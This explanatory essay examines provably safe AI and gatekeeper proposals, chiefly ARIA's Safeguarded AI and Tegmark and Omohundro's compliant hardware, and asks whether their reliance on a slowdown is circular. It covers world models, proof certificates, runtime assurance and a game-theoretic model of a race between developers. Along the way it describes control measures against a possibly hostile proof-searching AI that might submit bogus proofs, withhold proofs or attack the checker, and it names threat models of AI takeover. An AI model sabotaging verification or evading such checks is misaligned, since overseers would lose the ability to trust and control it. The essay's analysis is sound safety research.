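# Provable-safety plans and the slowdown they need: is gatekeeper AI circular?

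## What a gatekeeper AI is and how a safety proof works

Provably safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems whose safety people can establish by mathematical proof instead of by tests alone. One prominent design puts a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. A gatekeeper is a verified system, or a workflow of people and software, that lets an AI act only if a proof shows that the risk of harm stays below an agreed limit. A system is verified if a machine-checked proof shows that it meets a written specification. Some researchers who propose gatekeepers need advanced AI development to slow down while they finish the work, and they hope the finished systems will help restrain dangerous AI. Critics could call this plan circular, because gatekeepers seem to be needed to enforce the slowdown that gives researchers time to build them.

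The case for proof starts from the weakness of testing. Testers can find faults in an AI model, but finding none is little evidence about the inputs they did not try. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They would like AI safety to improve as bridge safety did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade; after civil engineers had a theory they could use for calculations, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

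### World model, safety specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, and they build that guarantee from three components.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Without one, a proof can cover only the relation between the software's inputs and outputs, not the harm those outputs might cause in the world. The model has to include every effect that bears on the safety specification, but it can leave out others. Where it cannot be exact, it should err towards allowing for too many effects. It also has to handle both events with a usable probability, such as a cloudy afternoon, which can be estimated from weather records, and events for which nobody has a defensible probability, such as what a saboteur will do. For the second kind, the model contains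 a set of possible behaviours, and the proof must hold for each of them.

The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, often an upper limit on the probability of harm. The limit is a social choice, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave to collective deliberation. Unlike the reward that developers use to train many AI systems, a specification must be possible to satisfy completely, so nothing pushes a system to keep optimising once it has met the specification.

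The verifier supplies evidence that outsiders can audit, showing that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing gets a 1, and a form of automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that make the system fail, gets a 4. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. At level 9, the verifier proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, which holds provided the world model is right.

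### One decision, for an electricity grid

The word "gatekeeper" in this sense comes largely from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which committed £59 million over four years to its Safeguarded AI programme. One of the programme's standard examples is balancing supply and demand on Britain's power grid. This cost £7 billion in 2022/23, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), so even a small improvement would be worth a lot. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, set out the workflow in its founding thesis.

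Suppose a grid operator wants a neural network to decide, minute by minute, which power stations and batteries should run. In the scheme described in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), engineers and AI assistants first write the world model together. The assistants extract physical parameters from spreadsheets, turn scientific papers into equations and fit the results to measurements. Each contribution is a patch to a shared model, and people audit every patch, as programmers review one another's code. Dalrymple limits these assistants to roughly human-level ability, but the AI that later searches for proofs may be far more capable.

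Next comes the specification. Dalrymple's example, in slightly simplified notation, is:

$$\Pr_{\omega\sim\Omega}\big[\,\exists v:\ \mathrm{Harmed}_{\mathrm{AI}}(v,\omega)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\mathrm{Harmed}_{\mathrm{Nothing}}(v,\omega)\,\big]<10^{-4}$$

Here ω is one way all the unknowns could turn out, including the wind, the demand for heating, and whether a transformer fails at six in the evening. The world model runs twice on the same ω, first with the AI controller in charge and then with an AI that does nothing. The outcome counts against the controller if any person v is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The probability of such an outcome must stay below 1 in 10,000.

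This standard is stricter than it looks because the harm an AI prevents doesn't offset the harm it causes. Take 10,000 equally likely futures, and suppose that without the AI a blackout would hurt people in three of them. A controller that prevents all three blackouts but hurts somebody in two other futures reduces the number of futures in which people are hurt from three to two. It still fails, because 2 in 10,000 is over the limit. The result also depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. For a grid, it would presumably mean leaving the present operators and their software in charge, but somebody has to decide that and write it down.

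Once the model and specification are in place, the operator trains the controller, and a separate AI searches for a proof that the controller satisfies the specification. The proof must cover every starting condition in a set that people have agreed in advance, including conditions no tester tried, such as a winter evening with a power line out of service. The operator may deploy the controller on the grid only if a small proof checker accepts the proof. The surrounding software can also produce a counterexample, a specific set of conditions in which the controller breaks the specification, which developers can use in further training.

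### Why a proof is hard to find and cheap to check

The searching AI provides a proof certificate, which is evidence that the specification holds, in a form that a simple program can check. Dalrymple lists many kinds. The barrier certificate is one of the easier kinds to explain, and a version for systems with random disturbances shows where a figure like 1 in 10,000 could come from.

Take a simpler requirement than the one above, namely that the grid should never enter a state that engineers have marked as unsafe. The certificate is a function B that assigns a number, zero or greater, to every possible state x of the grid, and it has to meet three conditions:

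- B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state, the expected value of B one step later is no higher than B is now.
- B is at most 1/10,000 in every permitted starting state.

A standard theorem of probability then shows that the chance of the grid ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 in 10,000. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with a hundredth of a penny, cannot borrow, and is never offered a favourable bet. Whatever the gambler's strategy, the chance of ever holding a whole pound is at most 1 in 10,000, because a higher chance would mean that the gambler could expect to make money on average.

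 For the pound, which is 10,000 times the opening stake, the limit is 1 in 10,000.

Finding such a function for a national grid controlled by a neural network is very hard, because there are endless candidates and nearly all of them break one of the conditions somewhere. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, thinks writing one by hand is hopeless for systems of this kind and proposes, in the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, training another neural network to serve as the certificate. Checking a certificate is easier, because it can divide the possible states into a finite number of regions and supply a bound for each, which the checker works through one by one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, where recognising the needle is the easy part, and they estimate that a proof checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written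 code.

This gap between finding and checking lets people use an AI they do not trust. A hostile searching AI can submit a bogus certificate, but then some condition fails and the checker rejects it. It can also withhold a genuine proof, but then the controller stays in the laboratory. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early sketch of the plan that Dalrymple published under the online name davidad, allows clever AI to change how much computing the check takes, but never whether its answer is correct.

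People still have to trust the checker. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple argues that it is small enough for people to verify by hand, with an interactive theorem prover such as Lean, which ends the regress of checkers checking checkers. He would also run the search inside a verified, sealed-off computing environment, since a very capable AI might otherwise attack the software around the checker. Ammann acknowledges that people must still trust the specification and the assumptions behind it. If the model of the grid is wrong, even a correct proof doesn't show that the real grid is safe.

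### When a proof fails or comes too late

The operator can seek one proof for the whole controller before deployment, or check each action as it comes. Checking each action is often more practical, but a grid cannot wait while a computer finishes a proof, and switching off a controller mid-task may be the most dangerous option. Dalrymple therefore includes a backup controller, using a design from Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning software that controls physical equipment).

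At each time step, the main controller outputs a command. A backup controller extends that command into a plan, a series of commands that ends somewhere the system can safely remain indefinitely. For example, a self-driving car pulls over and stops, and a drone lands. A decision module then checks the plan against a model of the system. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails, or the check runs out of time, the module discards it and carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

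Mehmood and colleagues prove that this architecture keeps the system safe whatever the two controllers output, if the system starts with a safe plan in store and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. The stored plan is safe at the start, what remains of a safe plan after one step is still safe, and only another safe plan can replace it. Neither controller needs to be verified. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks flying alone caused a collision, while the same networks inside this architecture kept all the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

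A module that rejected every plan would also be safe, but it would be useless. So Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem, that the backup never takes over if the main controller's commands always leave a way back to safety and the other two components do their jobs as well as possible.

A power grid can't stop safely the way a car can pull over, so its backup might be a cautious schedule that keeps more reserve power running than the day is likely to need. This costs money, but it is easier to prove things about such a schedule. Dalrymple accepts worse everyday performance from the backup in exchange for stronger guarantees across a wider range of situations. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a time limit. The operator deploys the AI for a fixed period, and if nobody can verify it again when the period ends, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode.

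### Checking one's own AI and restraining other people's

In the grid example, the operator chose to install the gatekeeper. Its role is to check whether the user's own AI may be deployed or may act. ARIA mostly uses "gatekeeper" in this sense, for a system that keeps AI agents within agreed guardrails in a given application. Such a gatekeeper does not constrain a rival company that runs its AI without one, because no checker receives that company's plans.

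The enforcement role is the additional job of restraining AI that other people build or run. It appears in the same body of work, usually at a larger scale. Dalrymple hopes that safeguarded systems will one day defend humanity against "rogue AIs", and that his proof-checking platform will let parties that distrust each other verify certificates from one another's AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want safety built into physical and digital infrastructure so that it holds even against hostile AI. One method is provably compliant hardware, meaning chips or devices that cannot run code without a valid proof of compliance.

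Proof checking alone is not enough to achieve that. Somebody must also put the chips into the world's data centres, or give a safeguarded AI the authority and the means to intervene. Dalrymple's list of safety problems includes the case where someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first. For that case he proposes a near-global limit on computing power, backed by monitoring, both of which are tools of government.

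The charge of circularity is about enforcement, and explaining it requires three more terms. A slowdown is a deliberate limit on the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time, whether by agreement, law or voluntary restraint. A full pause is the most extreme form. Interim enforcement is whatever makes developers keep to a slowdown before any gatekeeper can, from chip export controls and inspections to self-interest. The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build catastrophically dangerous AI and nothing reliable would stop them. The dangers in Dalrymple's *AI Neorealism* (2022) include a group using AI to take over the world, an AI doing so on its own, and economic pressure that gradually leaves people with no say over resources.

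A power company could adopt a gatekeeper for its own controller without anyone's permission. Ending the acute risk period, however, requires stopping people who never agreed to use one. Until a gatekeeper can do that, stopping them depends on interim enforcement.

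## What the plans say, and the argument that they are circular

The plans for provably safe AI differ greatly in how much restraining the verified systems would do. They also differ on who must act before such a system exists: the laboratories, a legislature, or a publicly funded team of mathematicians. Whether a plan is circular depends mainly on that first step.

### An AI that buys time

Dalrymple's earliest version was the most ambitious. In December 2022, writing as davidad, he asked how to build an AI that would end the acute risk period ethically, without creating worse risks of its own. He would have preferred AI that people could trust the way they trust a person of good character. But he feared that somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, before research into trustworthy AI succeeded. He therefore wanted a parallel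 project to build an "anti-AGI defensive TAI". TAI stands for transformative AI, which is powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

The main purpose of this system was thus to restrain other people's AI. Dalrymple described it as a stopgap that would hold off catastrophe while people worked out the deeper philosophy. It would begin by building infrastructure on a planetary scale, and the coalition behind it might let it run for some decades.

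In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), Kolly and Segerie give a fuller account, based on conversations with Dalrymple, who proofread it. In their version, stakeholders choose a "pivotal process", a large intervention that ends the danger, such as nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot. Before that, language models close to AGI would process about two million scientific papers and help write the world model. Dalrymple agreed that this would be one of humanity's biggest scientific projects, though he thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

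Kolly and Segerie liked the plan but had serious doubts. Training an AI in this way is slow and expensive, so they expected the major laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. The plan also has many parts, and all of them have to work. The AI would pursue goals that stakeholders had bargained over, so somebody would have to decide whether the stakeholders are countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how much weight each gets.

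They also published Dalrymple's roadmap, in which researchers would run the first experiments in the third quarter of 2023 and companies would start their own projects in the fourth. The laboratories would then formally agree to invest more in the plan, ideally in late 2024 or 2025 and no later than 2028. An international consortium to build the system would follow by 2029. Dalrymple's reason for the 2029 date was political. He didn't want people who favour rapid AI progress to experience the plan as a slowdown.

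In this plan the laboratories move first, voluntarily. *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* (2023), by Turan, Collins and colleagues, with contributions from Dalrymple, considers why they might refuse. The formal modelling and verification could slow a laboratory down. If every major laboratory accepted the slower pace, that would probably be good, because safety research would have more time. But if only some did, others might take a faster and riskier route.

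So Turan and colleagues wanted to show that the approach works before anyone had to commit to it. They proposed starting with modest tools for tasks such as participatory budgeting and running electricity grids. In the simplest version, the "world model" would be a council of experts writing down what they think a policy will lead to. The laboratories would still wait for a demonstration before committing, and the full system would still depend on their commitment. But a budgeting tool is far easier to build than a planetary defence and doesn't require a slowdown.

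### Chips that refuse, and a law that makes them

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro put the restraint into equipment rather than relying on a defensive AI that intervenes in the world. They imagine terrorists who use an AGI to design a virus, order the DNA from a laboratory and spread the virus with drones. At each step, a machine requires a proof of safety and doesn't receive one. The design software won't produce the virus, the chips in the data centre won't run uncertified AI, the DNA synthesiser won't operate and the drones won't fly. A chip factory wouldn't sell chips that lacked the built-in check.

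They add that whoever controls the chips, the factories that make them and the factories' supply chains can limit how fast frontier AI advances. This passage is more open to the charge of circularity than any other in these plans. If the hardware takes years to develop, and a slowdown has to provide those years, then the hardware needed to impose the slowdown will be ready only at the end of it.

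In the paper, Tegmark and Omohundro sound confident about timing. They cite AI systems that proved 56.5% of the theorems in a standard collection in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022, and they hope that AI will soon verify code without human help. Tegmark was more worried about time in his 2023 TED talk, *How to Keep AI Under Control*, where he accepted that provably safe AI would take time and work. He called for a pause in the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, and in the training of ever larger models that nobody understands. He did not want to pause all AI, because many of its benefits don't require superintelligence.

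Tegmark had supported a pause before. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published an open letter in 2023 asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. He told US senators in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that the pause was meant to let institutions and safety tools catch up. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk to other safety researchers, he said that people are closer to knowing how to build superintelligence than to knowing how to control it.

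Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts with a law that would require suppliers of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code with a proof of compliance. They compare this with US drug regulation. Companies spend heavily on clinical trials because the regulator won't let them sell a drug without evidence, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect an AI law to draw money into safety research in the same way. Under this plan, the law would come before much of the technology it refers to.

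In an earlier talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) went further and proposed making AGI illegal unless it comes with safety bounds that are at least quantitative. Nobody could supply such bounds for a general AI in 2023, so the law would have started as a ban and become an entry test only as verification improved. The law itself would have been the slowdown, and ordinary regulators would have enforced it.

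Tegmark later sketched an international version. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he wanted the United States and China each to set enforceable safety standards at home, as they do for other major industries. The two governments would then lead an effort to stop AGI development in places without those standards, such as North Korea.

### Guarantees as the terms of an agreement

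By 2024, Dalrymple put less hope in a single defensive AI and more in an agreement about how to use AI. In the most optimistic scenario of his ARIA thesis, scientists around the world agree that people can use frontier AI solely inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. They also agree that these systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AI, that within 15 years the defence would be good enough to make unrestricted superhuman agents safe, and that in the meantime the restricted systems could deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Dalrymple uses a simple payoff model to support the claim that developers might then find this route in their own interest.

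In this unusual kind of slowdown, the laboratories could keep their most powerful models and go on using them to write world models and search for proofs, but they could not put the models to work freely. That's still a lot to ask, because at the bottom of Dalrymple's range developers would forgo up to 95% of the value for as long as the restrictions lasted.

This plan starts with a research programme. ARIA pays for a demonstration that persuades scientists, and their consensus makes an agreement possible. Dalrymple wanted the modelling language and the proof checker to be open source so that countries could more easily check one another's certificates. But he wanted the machine-learning work kept secret under strict security, because it would also make AI easier to misuse. The programme would therefore depend on conventional safeguards, such as non-disclosure agreements and rules about devices,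 while it developed mathematical ones.

In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple added plans for joint workshops, research visits and information sharing with other countries, particularly those whose researchers are exempt from Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme. The scheme vets foreigners who want to work on sensitive subjects. The exempt countries include the United States but not China, so the early cooperation would have left out one of the two countries whose agreement matters most.

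The joint paper on guaranteed safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues is mostly about engineering, but one of the applications it describes is a small piece of enforcement, an AI that manages a data centre shared by many customers. The AI's specification covers the customers' contracts, protection against break-ins and compliance with the law, including any legal cap on computing power. Its world model describes how the centre divides resources and keeps customers separate, and assumes cryptographically secured hardware. If a customer tried to train a model larger than the cap allowed, the AI would refuse to supply the computing power.

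That system is a checker for its owner and an enforcer towards everyone who rents from the owner, but it applies a cap that a legislature has already set. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that technical solutions are not enough unless people adopt them globally, and they leave the politics largely to other writers. But they think proof certificates could help diplomats. They point out that several nuclear treaties became possible largely because each side could check that the other wasn't diverting nuclear material or equipment to weapons.

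### Four premises

The charge of circularity can be assembled from premises that these plans contain or seem to contain. Kolly and Segerie come close to it in their criticisms, but they don't call the plan circular. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The verified system needs more time than an unrestrained race allows.
2. Only a slowdown can supply that time.
3. A slowdown needs an enforcer.
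4. Only the verified system can be that enforcer.

To see how the premises combine, let *s* be the date on which the slowdown starts and *v* the date on which the verified system is ready to enforce it. Premises 1 and 2 imply that the slowdown must start before the system is ready. Premises 3 and 4 imply that it can't start until the system is ready. The plan would therefore have to satisfy

$$s<v\qquad\text{and}\qquad s\geq v,$$

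which no pair of dates can do.

Without premise 4, the contradiction disappears. The first three premises imply only that somebody has to enforce the slowdown while the work goes on. Builders of stone arches have a similar problem. An arch can't support itself until the last stone is in, so they lay the stones over a wooden frame and remove the frame at the end. Arches would be impossible to build only if nothing except another finished arch could hold up the stones.

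Suppose, then, that some other enforcer, such as a group of governments with inspectors and export controls, is ready on date *e*. The second condition becomes

$$s\geq\min(e,v),$$

and the plan is consistent as long as *e* comes before *v*. It may still fail, of course. The other enforcer has to be ready before somebody builds catastrophically dangerous AI, and it has to hold for the whole period from *s* to *v*. Kolly and Segerie's estimate suggests at least a year, while Dalrymple's thesis allows for up to 15. The two figures measure different things, since Kolly and Segerie were thinking of a halt to larger models while the laboratories build one system, and Dalrymple was counting the years until a defence against rogue AI is in place. A government that could manage the first might not manage the second.

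A weaker fourth premise, that a verified system would be the best enforcer, does not make the plans circular either. A less effective enforcer would only have to maintain the slowdown until the verified system is ready.

### Do the plans accept the premises?

Tegmark accepts the first two premises, since he asked for a pause partly to let safety tools catch up. Dalrymple accepts the first, at least for his early plan, which could succeed only if it came before AGI. Segerie's later review of that plan also supports the first premise. About two years after the original post, Segerie compared progress with the roadmap and found that the politics had advanced further than the mathematics. Dalrymple had secured ARIA's funding and published a joint manifesto with some of the best-known people in AI. A large team of mathematicians was working on the underlying theory, and language models were already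 more or less able to write formal models.

Two of the early experiments had not happened. One was a toy version of the plan inside a game like Super Mario, which would have shown outsiders how the pieces fit together. One commenter, who had studied the relevant branch of probability theory for half a year, couldn't work out what such a game would be. Segerie said the lack of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending this kind of research more to policymakers. He also found international coordination an even bigger bottleneck than he had expected. He still thought this was the only plan that could produce a very powerful AI able to end the acute risk period, but he doubted it would happen in time.

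His review is informal, and he says he isn't the best person to write it. But he helped make the plan known and wanted it to succeed, so his pessimism about the schedule is more telling than an opponent's would be. In 2026, ARIA's Ammann also judged timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before, and changed the programme accordingly.

The third premise has less support. In the thesis, Dalrymple expects developers to keep to the agreement out of self-interest, once they believe the research will succeed quickly enough. If he is right, the parties need a way to verify what the others are doing, but perhaps not an enforcer.

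Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to asserting the fourth premise. In *Provably safe systems* they see little sign that the regulations then being prepared would withstand competitive pressure and prevent AGI. Later they write that "normal political or corporate processes cannot stop these problems", and conclude that humanity needs infrastructure with provable protection. A reader who took the quotation literally could fairly ask who would pass and enforce the law on chips.

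In context, though, the second remark is narrower. It follows two examples of AI escaping its developers' control. The weights of a Meta model, the numbers that make it work, leaked within a week of its release to researchers, and an anonymous hacker altered an open-source chatbot and told it to destroy humanity. Tegmark and Omohundro are arguing that ordinary politics can't stop malicious people from running models they have already downloaded. Stopping them is far harder than regulating the few companies that make advanced chips. Their remark about regulation is a forecast about the rules governments were drafting in 2023, and it doesn't rule out stronger ones. They also warn that no amount of technical work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its own government. So their plan depends on governments functioning at least long enough to impose the mandate,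 but it doesn't explain how those governments would hold back frontier developers while engineers are still designing the chips.

Dalrymple's early plan is less circular than it looks because it involves two slowdowns, and the defensive AI enforces only the second. The first is shorter and takes place while the coalition is still building the defensive AI. It relies on commitments from the laboratories and a consortium of countries. The second may last for decades and gives researchers time to work on the deeper problems of alignment. For that period, Dalrymple seems to hold something close to the fourth premise, since in his comments as davidad he expected AGI to arrive first unless somebody built a system like the defensive AI. The charge of circularity is mistaken here if it assumes that the defensive AI enforces both slowdowns.

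That doesn't make the early slowdown easy. In the governance notes that Kolly and Segerie published with their post, Dalrymple concedes that his architecture does not directly address the governance of AI research. He argues that it makes cooperation more attractive, because a coalition could promise its members a fair say in how people use the result. The promise would persuade only leaders who think even the winner of a race would face a real risk of catastrophe, and he was more optimistic than some that many leaders already thought so. He also hoped early versions of the system could help allocate research money and computing power. Kolly and Segerie thought the plan might fail quickly if even some of the major laboratories stayed out. Dalrymple's only proposal that involves governments is a near-global limit on computing power.

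The charge of circularity doesn't apply to the paper on guaranteed safe AI. The data-centre manager the paper describes enforces a cap that already exists. Dalrymple and colleagues would like strong guarantees, but they also recommend investing in cheaper methods such as testing in the meantime, because nobody knows when AI will reach each level of danger.

None of the four plans, then, depends on the claim that only a verified system can enforce a slowdown. They are weak on the interim. They propose coalitions, legal mandates, consensus and caps, but give little detail on what happens to a developer who refuses to comply before the verified systems are ready.

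### The builder may be as dangerous as the thing it guards against

Even with a reliable interim enforcer, the plans would still use advanced AI to build the verified system. AI capable enough to do that may already be the kind that the system is supposed to protect people from.

This was Kolly and Segerie's main technical objection. They thought that writing the world model would take more ability than writing papers good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They also thought that AI could begin to improve itself, possibly in a runaway process, once it could write such papers. If so, the laboratories would reach the dangerous level before they could build the defence. If AGI arrived sooner than expected, there might be no time left to build it.

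Tegmark and Omohundro's plan faces a similar difficulty for a different reason. They want powerful AI to run as ordinary code with a proof attached, because the inner workings of a neural network are too messy to verify easily. One way to produce that code is to have an AI write out what it knows as code. They admit that this may take AGI or something more intelligent, because humans are the only species that can do it even fairly well. In that case the method would work only after somebody had built AGI, and they note that some researchers would consider that too late.

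Their alternative is to have a second AI study the first one's network and extract its knowledge from outside. Tegmark described a small test of this in 2023. He and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers, then used an automated tool to examine the network and produce a Python program that did the same thing. Using Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, they proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that were never in the training data. This shows that the method can work without a general AI as the examiner. However, people already knew how to add and could easily specify the procedure, so the test doesn't show how capable the examiner would have to be to extract something that nobody has ever written down.

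The difficulty depends on two levels of AI capability: *b*, the level needed to build the verified system, and *d*, the level at which a careless developer could cause a catastrophe. If *b* is lower than *d*, a slowdown can keep development between the two while the builders finish. A freeze below *b* would also deprive safety researchers of the tools they need. If *b* is equal to or higher than *d*, no level is both safe and sufficient to build the system, so somebody has to hold a dangerous model and use it only for the defence.

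Dalrymple's design deals with part of this problem, since the sealed environment and the proof checker let people use even a hostile AI to search for proofs. But Kolly and Segerie's objection concerns the AI assistants that help write the world model, and a proof checker cannot verify their work.

Sealing off one laboratory's model also leaves other laboratories' models uncontained. By the time a careful laboratory has an AI that can build a gatekeeper, its closest rivals may have AIs that can do comparable damage, with no obligation to seal them off unless somebody imposes one. Interim enforcement would therefore be hardest just as the defence became possible to build. For this reason, Kolly and Segerie concluded that the plan needs strong global coordination.

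They compared it with OpenAI's approach at the time, which was to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. OpenAI's approach seemed to need less capable AI, so they thought it might be more realistic. But they saw one advantage in Dalrymple's plan, which was that if it failed, it would at least not have destroyed the world through an AI race.

The two levels also help to compare the proposed slowdowns. Dalrymple's 2024 version would restrict how people use powerful models but let the models keep improving, which keeps capable models available as builders but also leaves dangerous ones in existence. Tegmark's pause on ever larger models would leave fewer dangerous ones, but it might halt development before it produces the AI his own plan needs. In the scheme that Nextgov reported, people write the specification, and a powerful, untrusted AI creates the tool and proves that it meets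 the specification. Tegmark could reply that this AI needs to excel only at programming and proof, not at persuading people or running a company. If such a specialist can do the work, a pause on general AI needn't stop anyone from building it. If the work takes broad knowledge of the world, as Kolly and Segerie thought, the pause would have to make an exception for the systems it was meant to prevent.

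## The view that developers would keep to an agreement out of self-interest

Some agreements don't need an enforcer, so a slowdown might not need one either, contrary to the third premise of the circularity charge. Drivers keep to one side of the road mostly because they don't want to crash. If developers thought that a race to unrestricted AI would probably end in disaster even for the winner, they might hold back for a similar reason, as long as they expected their rivals to hold back too. That slowdown could begin before any gatekeeper existed, so the plan would not be circular.

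Dalrymple models this idea mathematically in an appendix to his 2024 thesis. The model is small and rests on many assumptions, but he states them all, so readers can work out which ones matter.

### Two players and one choice

Two players, which could be companies or countries, simultaneously make a single choice between "safe" and "mainstream" development. A player who chooses safe uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over. A player who chooses mainstream accepts no such restriction. One player then wins the race, and the winner's AI either works as intended or causes an "accident", a catastrophe that leaves both players with nothing.

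Dalrymple gives an accident a value of 0 and winning a mainstream race without an accident a value of 1. His other figures are:

- The restrictions last 10 years, and meanwhile safe AI earns 16.9% of what mainstream AI would earn.
- The probability of an accident is 50% with mainstream development and 0.6% with safe development.
- Two players who make the same choice have equal chances of winning. A safe player facing a mainstream rival wins only 5% of the time.
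- The loser of a mainstream race keeps 10% of the value of winning.
- If the winner's design is safe, the loser gets at least 99% of what the winner gets, because Dalrymple envisages safe development as a multilateral project.

The cost of waiting depends on how much the players care about the future. Dalrymple discounts future returns at 5.33% a year, the US central bank's interest rate when he was writing. If γ is the value today of a pound received in a year's time, the share of mainstream value that a safe player keeps over the long run is

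$$\alpha=\alpha_0\,(1-\gamma^{T})+\gamma^{T},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{1.0533},$$

where α₀ is the 16.9% and T is the 10 years. At this rate, about 59% of the value of a permanent stream of income comes after the tenth year, and a safe player keeps all of that. The first ten years account for the other 41%, of which the player keeps about a sixth, or 7 percentage points. The total is 66%. So ten years of heavy restriction cost only a third of the long-run value, which is the main reason the agreement can look attractive.

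The four payoffs follow from these figures. If both players choose safe, each gets about 0.66. If both choose mainstream, each gets 0.28 on average, because half of the outcomes are accidents and the other half give each player an even chance of 1 or 0.1. If only one chooses safe, that player gets 0.08, because it usually loses and the winning rival has a 50% chance of causing an accident. The rival gets 0.51, because it nearly always wins but half of its wins end in accidents and are worth nothing.

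| | The other player chooses safe | The other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **You choose mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

### A stag hunt, if the players are frightened enough

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated. An agreement between such players collapses unless somebody enforces it.

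Dalrymple's figures produce a different game. A player who knows that the other will choose safe gets 0.66 by doing the same and only 0.51 by racing. The game is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both players choose safe and one in which both race, because in either case neither player can gain by changing course alone.

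So self-interest could sustain a slowdown, but it could equally sustain a race. The outcome depends on what the players expect of each other. Dalrymple doesn't say how much trust the safe choice requires, but it is easy to calculate from his payoffs. If *q* is the probability that the other player will choose safe, choosing safe is at least as good as racing when

$$0.66q+0.08(1-q)\ \geq\ 0.51q+0.28(1-q),$$

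which simplifies to

$$q\ \geq\ \frac{0.20}{0.15+0.20}\approx 0.57.$$

A player should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 57% likely to do the same. The threshold is above 50% because a player loses more by holding back when its rival races (0.20) than by racing when its rival holds back (0.15). Two players who knew nothing about each other and guessed 50% would both race.

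The other condition is that the players think an accident is likely enough. Let *p* be the probability that mainstream development ends in an accident. With Dalrymple's other figures unchanged, racing against a safe player is worth about 0.95(1 − *p*) + 0.03, which beats the 0.66 from mutual restraint whenever *p* is below about 34%. A player whose estimate is that low does better by racing whatever the other does, and if both players have such estimates, the game is a prisoner's dilemma after all. If a player's estimate is above about 93%, that player should choose safe development even if the rival races.

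This threshold matters because the model's 50% is not an estimate based on evidence about AI. Dalrymple calls it "minimally confident". If mainstream development either will or won't end in an accident, a guess of 50% is never more than 50 points from the truth, which makes it a reasonable way to express ignorance. But the players in the model cooperate only if they actually believe the risk is about that high. A developer who thinks it is 10% or 20% is worried by any normal standard and still has reason to race.

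### How sensitive the result is

Changing one part of Dalrymple's set-up at a time gives an idea of how robust the agreement would be. He supplies the alternative discount rate and the less favourable research outlook, but the other variations are only illustrations.

| Change to the original figures | Trust needed before choosing safe (calculated from the thesis's figures) |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
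| Discount rate of 1% a year | 32% |
| Restrictions last 13 years and safe AI earns 6% of mainstream returns | 87% |
| Player has an 80% chance of winning an open race | 69% |
| Player has a 20% chance of winning an open race | 29% |
| Loser of a mainstream race keeps 50% instead of 10% | 41% |
| Loser of a safe race gets less than about 49% of the winner's share | No amount is enough |

Patience greatly lowers the accident risk below which a player always races. At the 1% discount rate that Dalrymple uses for value in the distant future, that threshold falls from 34% to about 9%. A government that plans generations ahead might therefore keep to an agreement that a company answering to impatient investors would break, even if both believed the same things about AI.

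The last row shows that the decision to race depends heavily on whether the players expect the winner to share the benefits. In the model, a player who comes second in a safe race loses almost nothing. If each player instead expected the winner to keep most of the gains, both would race even with a 50% risk of catastrophe. A promise to share is hard to make credible ten years in advance, and nothing in the model would hold the winner to it.

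The row with 13 years and 6% is the most awkward for the plan. It comes from Dalrymple's own chart of how he hoped his research programme would change people's minds. He thought that people at the time of writing expected safe development to take 30 years and earn 3% of mainstream returns. On those terms both players would prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so they would have nothing to negotiate. A successful programme would change the perceived figures to 13 years and 6%, although Dalrymple marks the reality after such a programme as 10 years and a considerably higher return. The perceived figures would be just enough to make the game a stag hunt. Mutual restraint would be worth 0.53 and racing against a safe player 0.50, so a player would need to be 87% sure that the other would hold back. Dalrymple's headline conditions, less than 15 years and more than 5% of the value, are slightly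 too generous at the limit, because at 5% the restrictions would have to end within about 14 years.

### More than two players

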